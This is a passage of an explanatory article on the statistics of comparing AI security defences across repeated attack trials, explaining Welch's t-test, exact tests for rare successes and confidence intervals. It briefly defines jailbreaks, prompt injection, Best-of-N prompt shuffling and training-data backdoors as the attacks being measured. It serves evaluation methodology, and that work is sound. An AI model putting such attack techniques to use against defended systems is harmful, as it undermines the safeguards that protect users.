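# Comparing Defence Methods over Repeated Attack Trials: Welch's t-test, p-values and Their Limits

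## What is being compared when two defences face repeated attacks?

In AI security, a defence is any measure that makes an AI system harder to misuse, such as a filter on incoming text, a standing instruction to the model, extra training, or a program that blocks certain actions. Researchers test a defence by attacking the system it protects. They may use a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a web page or e-mail for an AI agent to find and obey. They may also use a backdoor, which an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed, so a lower rate is better for the defence.

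The results of these experiments vary by chance, so researchers repeat them, average the rates, and may then run a significance test to check whether chance alone could easily have produced the gap between two averages. They often use Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two independent samples and allows results to vary more under one defence than the other.

The basic unit is the attack trial, one use of an attack against a defended or undefended system. A judge decides whether the trial succeeded or failed. The judge can be a person, a program that searches the response for certain phrases, or a second language model with a list of criteria. A run is one full pass of the attack over a set of test cases under one seed, the number that starts a random generator and so fixes the random choices it controls. Researchers usually summarise a run by a single attack success rate (ASR).

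Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing two ASRs to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures are certain for the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better also applies to patients outside it. Similarly, an observed ASR is an estimate of an underlying success probability that nobody observes directly.

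That probability depends on how many tries make up an attempt. A jailbreak that works one time in a hundred on a given prompt will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one. The rates for two defences are comparable only if both defences face the same number of tries.

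### Where chance comes in

The target model is the most familiar source of randomness. A language model writes by drawing each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts changed a good deal. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

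Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the top candidate, but results can still vary between runs. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, used that setting and attributes its remaining variation to floating-point arithmetic and the state of background processes. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran an agent benchmark twice, changing only the seed of the Python interpreter, and 59 of 400 verdicts differed.

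Many attacks are random too. Best-of-N jailbreaking repeatedly shuffles and recapitalises a prompt until a version works, and Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, gave it a hundred versions of each prompt. Some attacks on image classifiers start with a random change to the picture and refine that change step by step. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, repeats its measurements over five seeds partly because of this randomness.

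A language model acting as judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies this variation together with the randomness of the attacks. It cites a finding by Schwinn and colleagues that such judges did, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. Machado and colleagues, however, found that their judge model and three volunteers agreed almost perfectly, though on just 52 responses from one model.

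Finally, the defence itself can vary. Some defences make random changes to a text before it reaches the model. Others are trained models, and retraining one with a new seed gives a somewhat different defence. Even a thousand attacks on one trained copy would not measure that variation, so *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports results for its basic classifier over four training seeds.

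### The same data in two forms

The invented experiment below tests defence A and defence B against ten attack prompts (P1 to P10), with five seeds each. A 1 marks a successful attack and a 0 marks a failed one.

| Defence | Seed | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P9 | P10 | Rate of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
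| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
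| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ones and zeros are trial-level data for 100 outcomes, with 20 successes in 50 trials against A and 10 in 50 against B. The last column holds run-level data, five rates for each defence. The rates can be computed from the outcomes, but they don't show which prompts succeeded. For example, seeds 4 and 5 of defence A both give 0.4, although prompts P3 and P9 succeeded under seed 4 and P5 and P7 succeeded instead under seed 5.

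Many papers publish only run-level results. *SecureGARD* (2026), on a defence for agents that use software tools, lists one rate for each of four seeds, followed by the mean and standard deviation. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.0 ± 0.0 over 1,908 attacked executions.

The form of the data determines which tests the researcher can use. If each defence has five rates, a t-test or a rank-based test is suitable. Counts of successes and failures need a test for counts, such as Fisher's exact test. Because both defences here faced the same prompts under the same seeds, the trial-level data also allow a comparison paired by prompt and seed, which is impossible with only the two defences' averages.

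### The vocabulary of a test

A's five rates average 0.40 and B's average 0.20. The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically lies from its average. Calculating it means squaring each run's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. The result is 0.07 for A and 0.10 for B. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives about 0.032 for A and 0.045 for B. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same. Papers print either one after a "±" sign, so readers have to check which.

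The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that A and B have the same true mean rate, the value that the average would approach over ever more runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. Welch's test on the ten run rates gives a p-value of about 0.008, so if A and B were equally good, about eight experiments in a thousand would show a gap at least this large relative to the scatter, in either direction. A p-value is not the probability that A and B are equally good.

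Researchers choose a significance level beforehand, usually 0.05, and declare a difference if the p-value falls below it. This level is also the false-positive rate they accept, which is how often they would declare a difference when there is none. Suppose someone entered defence A twice under two names and repeated the ten-run experiment many times. If the test's assumptions held, about 5% of the repetitions would produce a false positive. If they didn't, the rate could be higher or lower.

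Power is how often the test detects a true difference of a stated size. If the true rates were 0.20 apart and the runs varied as much as they do in the table, the test would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten with five runs per defence. With a true gap of 0.10, it would do so only about one time in three. Published experiments can also have low power. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* had 40 trials per condition and reports that Fisher's test had a power of 0.84 for telling a 0% success rate from a 20% one, but 0.21 for telling 0% from 10%, which would need about 80 trials per condition to reach a power of 0.80. A non-significant result with 40 trials per condition is therefore weak evidence against a ten-point improvement.

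If an experiment were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0.07 to 0.33. This is more informative than the p-value alone because it shows that B looks better but that its advantage could be slight or very large. Intervals are wider when samples are small. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, notes that a 20% success rate over 20 attacks has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 42%.

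The t-test on the run rates gives a p-value of 0.008. Fisher's exact test on 20 successes in 50 against 10 in 50 gives 0.049, and McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the cells where the attack beat one defence and not the other (11 against A and 1 against B), gives 0.006. All three calculations are correct. Fisher's test treats the fifty trials per defence as unrelated draws, although they repeat the same ten prompts. P1 and P2 succeed most of the time and P4, P8 and P10 never do, so the run rates vary less than they would with unrelated draws, and the t-test gives a more precise estimate. That precision applies only to these ten prompts and should not be extended to untested ones.

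### What defence papers do

Many papers report only an average attack success rate (ASR). Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that about 5% used statistics to account for variation in ASR. None of the eight papers from 2025 did.

Swenor and Kalita (2022) give an older example of a t-test over five repetitions in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*. They tested two defences for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Both defences make random word changes of their own and then take a majority vote. Each defence faced seven attacks that misspell or replace words, five times per attack and mostly on 100 reviews. Against BAE, an attack that swaps important words for similar ones, the two defences reached accuracies of 80.8% ± 1.47 and 78.4% ± 3.14. The model had scored 80% before any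 attack.

The paper then compares the defended accuracy with that 80% using a t-test, but does not specify the type of t-test or report p-values. It concludes that accuracy returned to its original level "within statistical significance" for six of the seven attacks. A non-significant difference does not establish equality, especially with only five runs. The conclusion also does not fit every result. Against the misspelling attack DeepWordBug, the first defence scored 76.6% ± 1.85, and a test of five such runs against a fixed 80% gives a p-value of roughly 0.02, which is a significant shortfall. The paper never tests the two defences against each other, so its statistics do not show which is better.

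More recent papers use several kinds of t-test. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies Welch's test to nine random initialisations per method, though it compares attacks on the privacy of training images, not defences. *RealGuard* (2026) compares three training runs of a safeguard model with a competitor's fixed score, and states that the test assumes independent, normally distributed scores. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) pairs its results by attack family. It reports p = 0.031 on ASR for one configuration and warns that five families give the test limited power.

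Rank tests are an alternative when the scores do not follow a bell curve. Machado and colleagues used a judge to grade every response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). They compared the grades over 520 prompts with the Mann-Whitney test, which puts all the grades in order and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. One of their comparisons in effect tests a very simple defence, an opening instruction telling the model to be cautious and harmless. Under an attack that encodes the request in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, the ASR for Llama 2 was 22% with the instruction and 31% without it (p = 0.01). For one version of the Zephyr model, the rates were 12% with it and 10% without (p = 0.95). Both groups used the same prompts, but the Mann-Whitney test does not use this pairing. *SkillShield* (2026), on defences for coding agents, does use pairs, in a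 Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but has only eight malware families to rank.

For plain counts, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would split the successes between two conditions at least as unevenly as observed. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the chi-square test, an approximate test for the same kind of counts, and states that the test treats the prompts as independent.

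Other papers compare confidence intervals. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the ASR with and without its defence, over 70 attack tasks per combination of model and domain, and treats non-overlapping intervals as evidence of a real reduction. It adds McNemar's test because both conditions used the same tasks. Non-overlapping intervals are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals do not show that there is none. In the invented table, the intervals for A (about 0.31 to 0.49) and B (about 0.08 to 0.32) overlap slightly, even though Welch's test shows a clear difference.

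Papers still often report a mean or a single rate with no measure of spread. *SCOUT* (2025), on backdoors in language models, averages five runs and reports only the averages. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, reports single rates in a large grid. In one part of the grid, one defence lets through 75% of the attacks and another 3%, and few readers will want a significance test for a gap that large. In another part, the rates are 5% and 1%, and the order of those two defences is much less certain. *MARS* (2025), on backdoors in models that several parties train jointly, answers "yes" to a checklist question about error bars and gives as its reason that every defence ran under the same random seed. A shared seed can make the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the result would vary under another seed.

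All these procedures are meant to test whether the same defence would come out ahead if the researchers ran the experiment again. Running it again may mean using new seeds with the old prompts, new prompts, or a newly trained defence, and a test covers only the kinds of variation included in the repetitions. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) compares backdoor defences for systems that detect network intrusions. When the number of seeds increased from three to six, the ASR of one defence rose from 0.36 to 0.48. On another dataset, the three-seed pilot had suggested a large and statistically significant gap, which did not persist with the three extra seeds.

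## How does Welch's t-test work, and why do researchers choose it?

A t-test compares the gap between two averages with how much that gap would vary if researchers repeated the experiment. It divides the gap by its standard error to get the statistic t, so a t of 3 means the gap is three standard errors wide. The p-value is how often a t at least that large would occur if the two true means were equal, and this depends on how much the runs of each defence vary.

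### The Behrens-Fisher problem

If researchers knew the true standard deviation for each defence, t would follow the normal bell curve, and any value beyond 1.96 in either direction would give a p-value below 0.05. In practice they estimate the standard deviations from the same few runs. Sometimes the runs happen to lie close together, the standard error comes out too small, and t comes out too large. The t-distribution allows for this by having heavier tails than the normal curve, and a number called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy they are. With 8 degrees of freedom, t has to pass 2.31 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and with 4 it has to pass 2.78.

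Student's t-test, the older two-sample test, assumes that both groups have the same true variance (the square of the standard deviation), so it combines all the runs into one "pooled" estimate of that variance. Under this assumption, the unknown variance cancels out of t. For normally distributed data, t then follows the t-distribution exactly, with degrees of freedom equal to the total number of runs minus two.

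If the variances differ, they don't cancel out of t, and its distribution depends on the ratio of the two true variances, which is unknown. Comparing two means under these conditions is called the Behrens-Fisher problem, after Walter-Ulrich Behrens, who wrote about it in 1929, and Ronald Fisher, who proposed a solution in 1935. Fisher's solution was controversial because a test at the 5% level rejected true null hypotheses at a rate other than 5%.

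A simple exact test is to pair each run of A with a run of B at random and test whether the average difference within pairs is zero. However, five runs per defence then yield only five differences and 4 degrees of freedom, and a different random pairing would give a different p-value. Most researchers instead use an approximation that B. L. Welch developed in papers of 1938 and 1947. F. E. Satterthwaite published a more general version in 1946, and some software labels the test with his name. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) also credits a 1936 paper by H. Smith.

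### The statistic and its degrees of freedom

Suppose defence A has m runs and defence B has n. Let a be the variance of A's run rates divided by m, and b the variance of B's run rates divided by n. These are the squares of the two standard errors. Welch's statistic is

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(a + b)

and its degrees of freedom are

(a + b)² / [ a²/(m − 1) + b²/(n − 1) ]

The first formula uses each group's own variance to estimate the uncertainty in that group's average. Student's t-test would use the pooled variance for both groups.

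The second formula measures how reliable a + b is as an estimate. For normal data with true variance σ², a variance estimated from m runs is itself random, with mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴/(m − 1). Adding the contributions of A and B gives the variance of a + b. Welch approximated a + b by a single variance estimate with the same mean and variance. Such an estimate, with mean M and ν degrees of freedom, has variance 2M²/ν. Setting this equal to the variance of a + b and solving for ν gives the formula, with sample variances in place of the unknown true ones. This substitution is one reason why the test is only approximate.

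The resulting degrees of freedom always lie between the smaller of m − 1 and n − 1 and the m + n − 2 of Student's test. With equal numbers of runs, they reach the maximum when a and b are equal. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from A, they approach m − 1, because B's runs then provide almost no information about the size of the error. The value is usually not a whole number. Software uses it unrounded, while Ruxton (2006), in *The unequal variance t-test is an underused alternative to Student's t-test*, describes the convention of rounding it down before looking up a printed table.

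### A worked example

In another invented experiment, defence A has five runs with a mean ASR of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Defence B has five runs with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

The variances are 0.0144 and 0.0016. Dividing each by five gives a = 0.00288 and b = 0.00032, which add up to 0.0032. The square root of that sum, 0.0566, is the standard error of the gap. The gap is 0.14, so t = 0.14 / 0.0566, or about 2.47.

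Defence A contributes 90% of the sum of the two variance terms, and B contributes 10%. Since both defences have five runs, the formula for the degrees of freedom reduces to 4 / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 4 / 0.82, or about 4.9.

Student's test averages the two variances to get a pooled variance of 0.008. Its standard error is √(0.008 × (1/5 + 1/5)), which is again 0.0566. The two tests always give the same t when both groups have the same number of runs.

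| | Student's test | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.0566 | 0.0566 |
| t | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Degrees of freedom | 8 | 4.9 |
| t needed for p < 0.05 | 2.31 | 2.59 |
| p-value | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 0.01 to 0.27 | −0.01 to 0.29 |

The p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05 only because the tests compare the same t with different t distributions. Student's test has 8 degrees of freedom because it uses all ten runs to estimate one common variance. If A's runs truly vary three times as much as B's, most of the uncertainty in the gap comes from A's five runs, and Student's threshold of 2.31 is too low. By Welch's approximation, Student's test would then produce false positives in about 7% of experiments, not 5%.

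Readers should not make much of the difference in significance, because both analyses estimate that B lowers the ASR by 14 percentage points, and both intervals run from practically no improvement to more than 25 points. In a statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft advise against trying to explain the difference between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, and the difference between 0.038 and 0.057 deserves little more weight. For the earlier table of ten prompts, Welch's test has 7.2 degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.008, while Student's test gives p = 0.006.

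Still, a paper that says only "we used a t-test" doesn't specify which t-test, and the choice can change its conclusion. Curtis points out in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's* that R's standard function performs Welch's test by default. The usual Python function, `ttest_ind` in the SciPy library, performs Student's test unless the user sets `equal_var=False`. With default settings, the example is therefore significant in Python but not in R. The degrees of freedom usually show which test a researcher ran, and Ruxton relied on them when he surveyed published papers that said only "t-test".

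### Why a defence may change the spread

Attack success rates rarely fit Student's assumption of equal variances, which would be reasonable if a defence lowered every run's rate by the same amount. If each run has 100 test cases that succeed or fail independently with the same probability, chance alone gives the run rates a standard deviation of 0.05 at a true rate of 0.50, but only about 0.022 at a true rate of 0.05. A defence that works well therefore tends to reduce the variation between runs as well as their average success rate.

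In the worked example, with 100 cases per run, this kind of chance alone would give standard deviations of about 0.049 at a rate of 0.42 and 0.045 at 0.28, which are almost equal. A standard deviation of 0.12 would suggest that something else also varies between A's runs, such as the outcome of training.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a large difference of this sort. The paper compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences for models that an attacker can retrain because their weights are public, using a harmful score for which lower is better. Under one seed, RepNoise had done better than BECON against two versions of the attack, so the researchers repeated both comparisons with three seeds. In the version with 20 epochs (passes over the attacker's training data), RepNoise scored 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 (mean 32.33, standard deviation 14.84), and BECON scored 27.47,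 24.61 and 24.57 (mean 25.55, standard deviation 1.66).

BECON has the better average, but Welch's test on these six scores gives t = 0.79 with about 2.05 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.51. RepNoise accounts for nearly 99% of the uncertainty, so the degrees of freedom are close to the 2 that its three seeds would give alone. Student's test would use 4 degrees of freedom and give p = 0.48. Neither test supports a claim that the methods differ on average. The difference in stability is easier to see, and it matters to someone who plans to train and release a single model, because a RepNoise model might score 16 or 44.

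### The case for Welch's test as the default

The main evidence for Welch's test comes from simulations. A researcher has a computer draw two samples from distributions with the same mean, runs both tests, repeats this many times and counts the false positives, which should come to about 5% at the 0.05 level. Ruxton presents results of this kind from Coombs, Algina and Oltman (1996), who used normal distributions:

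| Size of group 1 | Size of group 2 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | False positives, Student | False positives, Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 25 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 4.8% |

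Student's test goes badly wrong only when the groups differ in both size and spread, because the pooled variance gives more weight to the larger group. In the fourth row, the larger group varies less, so the pooled variance is too low for the small, noisy group. The true standard error of the gap between the means is about 1.23, but pooling puts it near 0.91, so t is about a third too large. In the fifth row, the larger group is the noisy one, so pooling overstates the standard error by about a third and the test misses differences it should find.

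The errors of Student's test are small when the groups are the same size. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide, finds the same for skewed data after a logarithmic transformation. Its simulations ran each test on 2,000 pairs of samples for each setting. Both tests did reasonably well with equal sample sizes, even when the spreads differed, but Welch's did much better when size and spread both differed. Many defence papers give each defence the same number of seeds, so their choice of test will usually matter only when the p-value is near the threshold, as in the worked example.

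Ruxton still recommends Welch's test because it loses so little power. When Student's test has more power, Lakens (2015), drawing on calculations by Moser, Stevens and Watts (1989), puts the difference at one or two percent in most situations. It reaches about four percent when the group sizes are as unequal as 20 and 2,000. Adding a few participants to the smaller group, sometimes only one, makes up the usual loss. Welch's test loses power because it has to estimate the degrees of freedom. If two defences with five runs each have equal true variances, the correct number is 8, but the formula gives less than 8 whenever the sample variances differ by chance.

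Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) also recommend that psychologists use Welch's test by default. They conclude that it controls false positives better when variances differ and loses little when they are equal. Anyone taking figures from the article should consult the later *Correction* (Delacre, Lakens and Leys, 2022). Ruxton allows one exception, where a logical, physical or biological argument makes equal variances very likely. It is hard to think of such an argument for two defences that work by different means.

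Critics of the recommendation include de Winter (2025), in *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*. He confirms that Welch's test keeps the false-positive rate near 5% for normal data with unequal sizes and spreads. But he considers the case Welch designed the test for, equal means with unequal variances, often implausible, because groups that differ in spread usually differ in their means as well. This objection seems weaker for defences. In the other version of the attack in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, which used a different learning rate, RepNoise scored 32.68 ± 20.06 and BECON 33.43 ± 0.79. Three seeds can't establish that the true means are equal, but defences can evidently have similar averages and very different spreads.

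### Why not test the variances first?

A seemingly careful procedure is to test whether the variances are equal, then use Student's test if they seem to be and Welch's if they don't. Researchers often use Levene's test for the first step. It replaces each value with its distance from its group's average, then checks whether the average distance differs between the groups. In the table of ten prompts, A's five run rates lie on average 0.04 from their mean and B's lie 0.08 from theirs. Levene's test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the difference in spread is not significant.

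With so few runs, that result means little. In the worked example, A's variance is nine times B's, but an F-test for equal variances gives a p-value of 0.056. A researcher following the two-step procedure would conclude that the variances were similar enough, switch to Student's test and report p = 0.038. They would have accepted the equal-variance assumption in a case where the outcome depends on it.

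Testing for equal variances first, then using the result to choose between Student's and Welch's tests, causes problems even with larger samples. The chosen test no longer has its stated false-positive rate, because the researcher chose it by looking at the same data. Sometimes the sample variances happen to look alike when the true ones differ, and the researcher then uses Student's test. Ruxton cites several simulation studies in which this two-step procedure controlled false positives less well than using Welch's test every time. He also warns about software such as SPSS, which prints both results side by side. The researcher should decide in advance which one to read, to avoid the temptation to report whichever is significant.

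### What the test still assumes

Welch's test drops the assumption of equal variances and keeps the others that Student's test makes.

The observations must be independent, both within each group and between the two groups. Run rates are independent only if each run adds new variation of the kind the claim is about. The test also does not use pairing. If A and B faced the same prompts under the same seeds, their rates may rise and fall together. The formula √(a + b) has no term for this, so it will usually overstate the uncertainty of the gap.

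The averages must also be close to normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values tend towards the normal curve even when the single values do not. Ruxton mentions a rule of thumb of at least 30 observations across the two groups. In his survey of the journal *Behavioral Ecology*, 47 of the 61 tests with stated sample sizes had fewer. A comparison of five seeds with five seeds has only ten. With so few runs, whether the averages are close to normal depends heavily on the shape of the data. A run's rate may already be roughly normal if it is an average over hundreds of test cases, but not if it lies close to 0 or 1, where it can vary much further in one direction than in the other.

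Welch's test has performed worst on skewed data of this kind. Curtis (2024), in the journal *Statistical Papers*, found this problem when testing whether rare genetic variants are linked to psoriasis. Welch's test was systematically biased and produced too many false positives when the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and sample sizes were unequal. Curtis therefore recommends Student's test to users of R. De Winter also finds too many false positives when distributions are skewed and sample sizes are unequal. Rare attack successes produce counts similar to Curtis's, so his warning applies particularly to strong defences, especially if one defence has many more runs than the other.

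Switching to a rank test is not a general remedy. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* compares tests on several skewed distributions. The highest false-positive rate for Welch's test was 8.3%, with two lognormal distributions that had unequal variances. The Wilcoxon rank test's rate in the same case was 49.1%. A rank test is sensitive to differences in shape as well as in mean, so it can reject when the means are equal.

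Ruxton suggests ranking all the values together and applying Welch's test to the ranks. In simulations by Zimmerman and Zumbo (1993), with groups of 6 and 18 and three times the standard deviation in the smaller group, this gave 5.3% false positives, compared with 10.8% for the Mann-Whitney test. However, it tests for a difference in average rank rather than in average ASR. De Winter prefers to compare the whole distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Anderson-Darling test. That would suit a comparison like RepNoise and BECON, where the spread itself matters, but it would require many more than three seeds.

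Finally, each sample must be large enough to estimate its variance, and five runs is a very small sample for this. For normal data, a standard deviation of 0.12 from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.34, and for one of 0.04 the interval is about 0.02 to 0.11. The 4.9 degrees of freedom in the worked example are therefore also a rough estimate.

The estimate fails when every run gives the same rate. *SecureGARD* reported an ASR of 0.0 ± 0.0 over four seeds. If another defence also scored zero in every run, √(a + b) would be zero and t would be undefined. If the other defence's rates varied, the formula would still return a p-value, but it would treat *SecureGARD*'s mean of zero as known without error. Four runs do not justify that, because a defence with a small true ASR can easily score zero in all of them.

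## What happens when outcomes are only success or failure, and successes are rare?

When every attack trial either succeeds or fails, the success rate also determines how much the outcomes vary. If a success is scored as 1, a failure as 0, and the true ASR is p, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). This variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

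Researchers don't know the true attack success rate (ASR), so they estimate the variance from the observed rate. Chance therefore affects both the observed rate and its apparent precision. Suppose a defence with a true ASR of 5% faces 20 attack trials. The true standard error of the observed rate is 4.9 percentage points. In 36% of such experiments, however, no attack succeeds, so the defence looks perfect and the estimated standard error is zero. The t-distribution does not account for this, because its derivation requires the sample variance to be independent of the sample mean. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that binary data violate this condition.

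### When one defence stops every attack

If no attack succeeds against defence B, B's term, b, in Welch's standard error, √(a + b), is zero. The standard error and the degrees of freedom then depend only on the trials against defence A.

The number of trials against B therefore doesn't affect the result. Suppose 5 of 100 attacks succeed against A and none succeed against B. Welch's test gives t = 2.28 and a p-value of about 0.025, whether B faced 10 attacks, 100 or 10,000. Ten failed attacks are very weak evidence that B is better than A, since a defence with a true ASR of 5% would stop ten in a row about 60% of the time. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1.0 if B faced 10 attacks and 0.059 if it faced 100.

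Welch's test can have a very high false-positive rate when successes are rare and sample sizes are unequal. If both defences have a true ASR of 5%, and A faces 100 attacks while B faces 10, the test gives p < 0.05 in about 44% of experiments. Nearly all of these false positives occur when B happens to stop all ten attacks. This is an extreme case of the problem Curtis warns about with rare counts and unequal sample sizes.

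If no attack succeeds against either defence, t is undefined. If every attack succeeds against one defence and none succeeds against the other, t is infinite, which would imply a p-value of zero even with only two trials per defence.

Constant results also occur outside security. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) tested AI agents that play video games, with 12 episodes per condition. In their agents, a slow model advises a fast one, either in text or through vectors of numbers. On Q*bert, one version scored 125 in all 12 episodes with text advice and 50 in all 12 with vectors. The agent always took its top-ranked action, so every episode within a condition followed the same course.

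Li and Shi state that Welch's test is undefined or unreliable when a condition has zero variance. They use the Mann-Whitney test if one condition is constant and say they claim no p-value if both are. Their results table nevertheless includes p < 0.001 for the Q*bert comparison, with a note that such values are "mechanical". When the agent instead sampled its actions at a temperature of 1.0, vectors overtook text, averaging about 250 to text's 88. Twelve identical episodes had provided little more information than one. A defended chatbot at temperature zero can produce the same false consistency if researchers repeat a single attack prompt.

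Summarising the trials as run rates does not solve the problem. Suppose all five of B's runs have an ASR of zero, and A has successes under only one of its five seeds. Then t is exactly 1 and the p-value is 0.37, whether one attack succeeded under that seed or all of them did.

### One table, several p-values

Now suppose each defence faces ten independent attack trials, with four successes against A and none against B. Scored as zeros and ones, A has an average of 0.4, a sample variance of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.163. B adds nothing, so t = 0.4 / 0.163, or 2.45, with 9 degrees of freedom. Other tests give different p-values for the same data:

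| Test | Two-sided p-value for 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 0.025 |
| Chi-square test, without correction | 0.025 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.037 |
| Barnard's test | 0.042 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.042 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.087 |

Fisher's test holds the total fixed at four successes and calculates how likely each split between A and B would be by chance. There are 4,845 ways to choose four trials out of twenty, and in 210 of them all four are trials against A, a probability of 4.3%. The opposite split, with all four successes against B, has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 8.7%.

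Four to none is the most extreme way to split four successes, so Fisher's test cannot give a p-value below 0.087 for two groups of ten with four successes in total, however different the defences are. Because only a few p-values are possible, the test's false positive rate is usually below its stated level. With ten trials per defence and a true ASR of 20% for both, the false positive rate is about 0.8% at the 0.05 level, and it never rises above about 1.3% at any shared ASR. This reduces the test's power, so it will miss many real differences in small experiments.

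Fisher's test is "exact" because its false-positive rate never exceeds the stated level. Other tests, such as Barnard's from 1945, have the same guarantee. Barnard's test fixes only the number of trials per defence, which researchers usually decide in advance, while Fisher's also fixes the total number of successes. For every ASR that the two defences might share, Barnard's test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. It then reports the largest total, which in the example is 0.042, at a shared rate of 50%. At 20%, the overall rate in the data, the total is 0.030.

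Boschloo's test, from 1970, works the same way but uses Fisher's p-value to rank how extreme each result is. It always has at least as much power as Fisher's test. Here it gives the same p-value as Barnard's test because the same results count as extreme in both, though the two p-values can differ for other tables.

With ten trials per defence, Welch's test and Barnard's test reject exactly the same results at the 0.05 level, and both have a false-positive rate of at most 4.2%, so Fisher's p-value of 0.087 does not show that Welch's 0.037 is wrong. That limit on the false-positive rate is not guaranteed for Welch's test in other designs, as the comparison of 100 trials with 10 shows. A researcher who wants an exact test for two independent sets of trials can use Barnard's or Boschloo's and lose less power than with Fisher's. They should choose the test before seeing the results, since the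 p-values in the table fall on both sides of 0.05.

### Confidence intervals near zero

The usual confidence interval for a success rate, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has the same weakness as Welch's test because it also relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). After zero successes, it runs from 0% to 0%. After three successes in 100 trials, it runs from about −0.3% to 6.3%, although a success rate can't be negative.

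Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 sets. They computed intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

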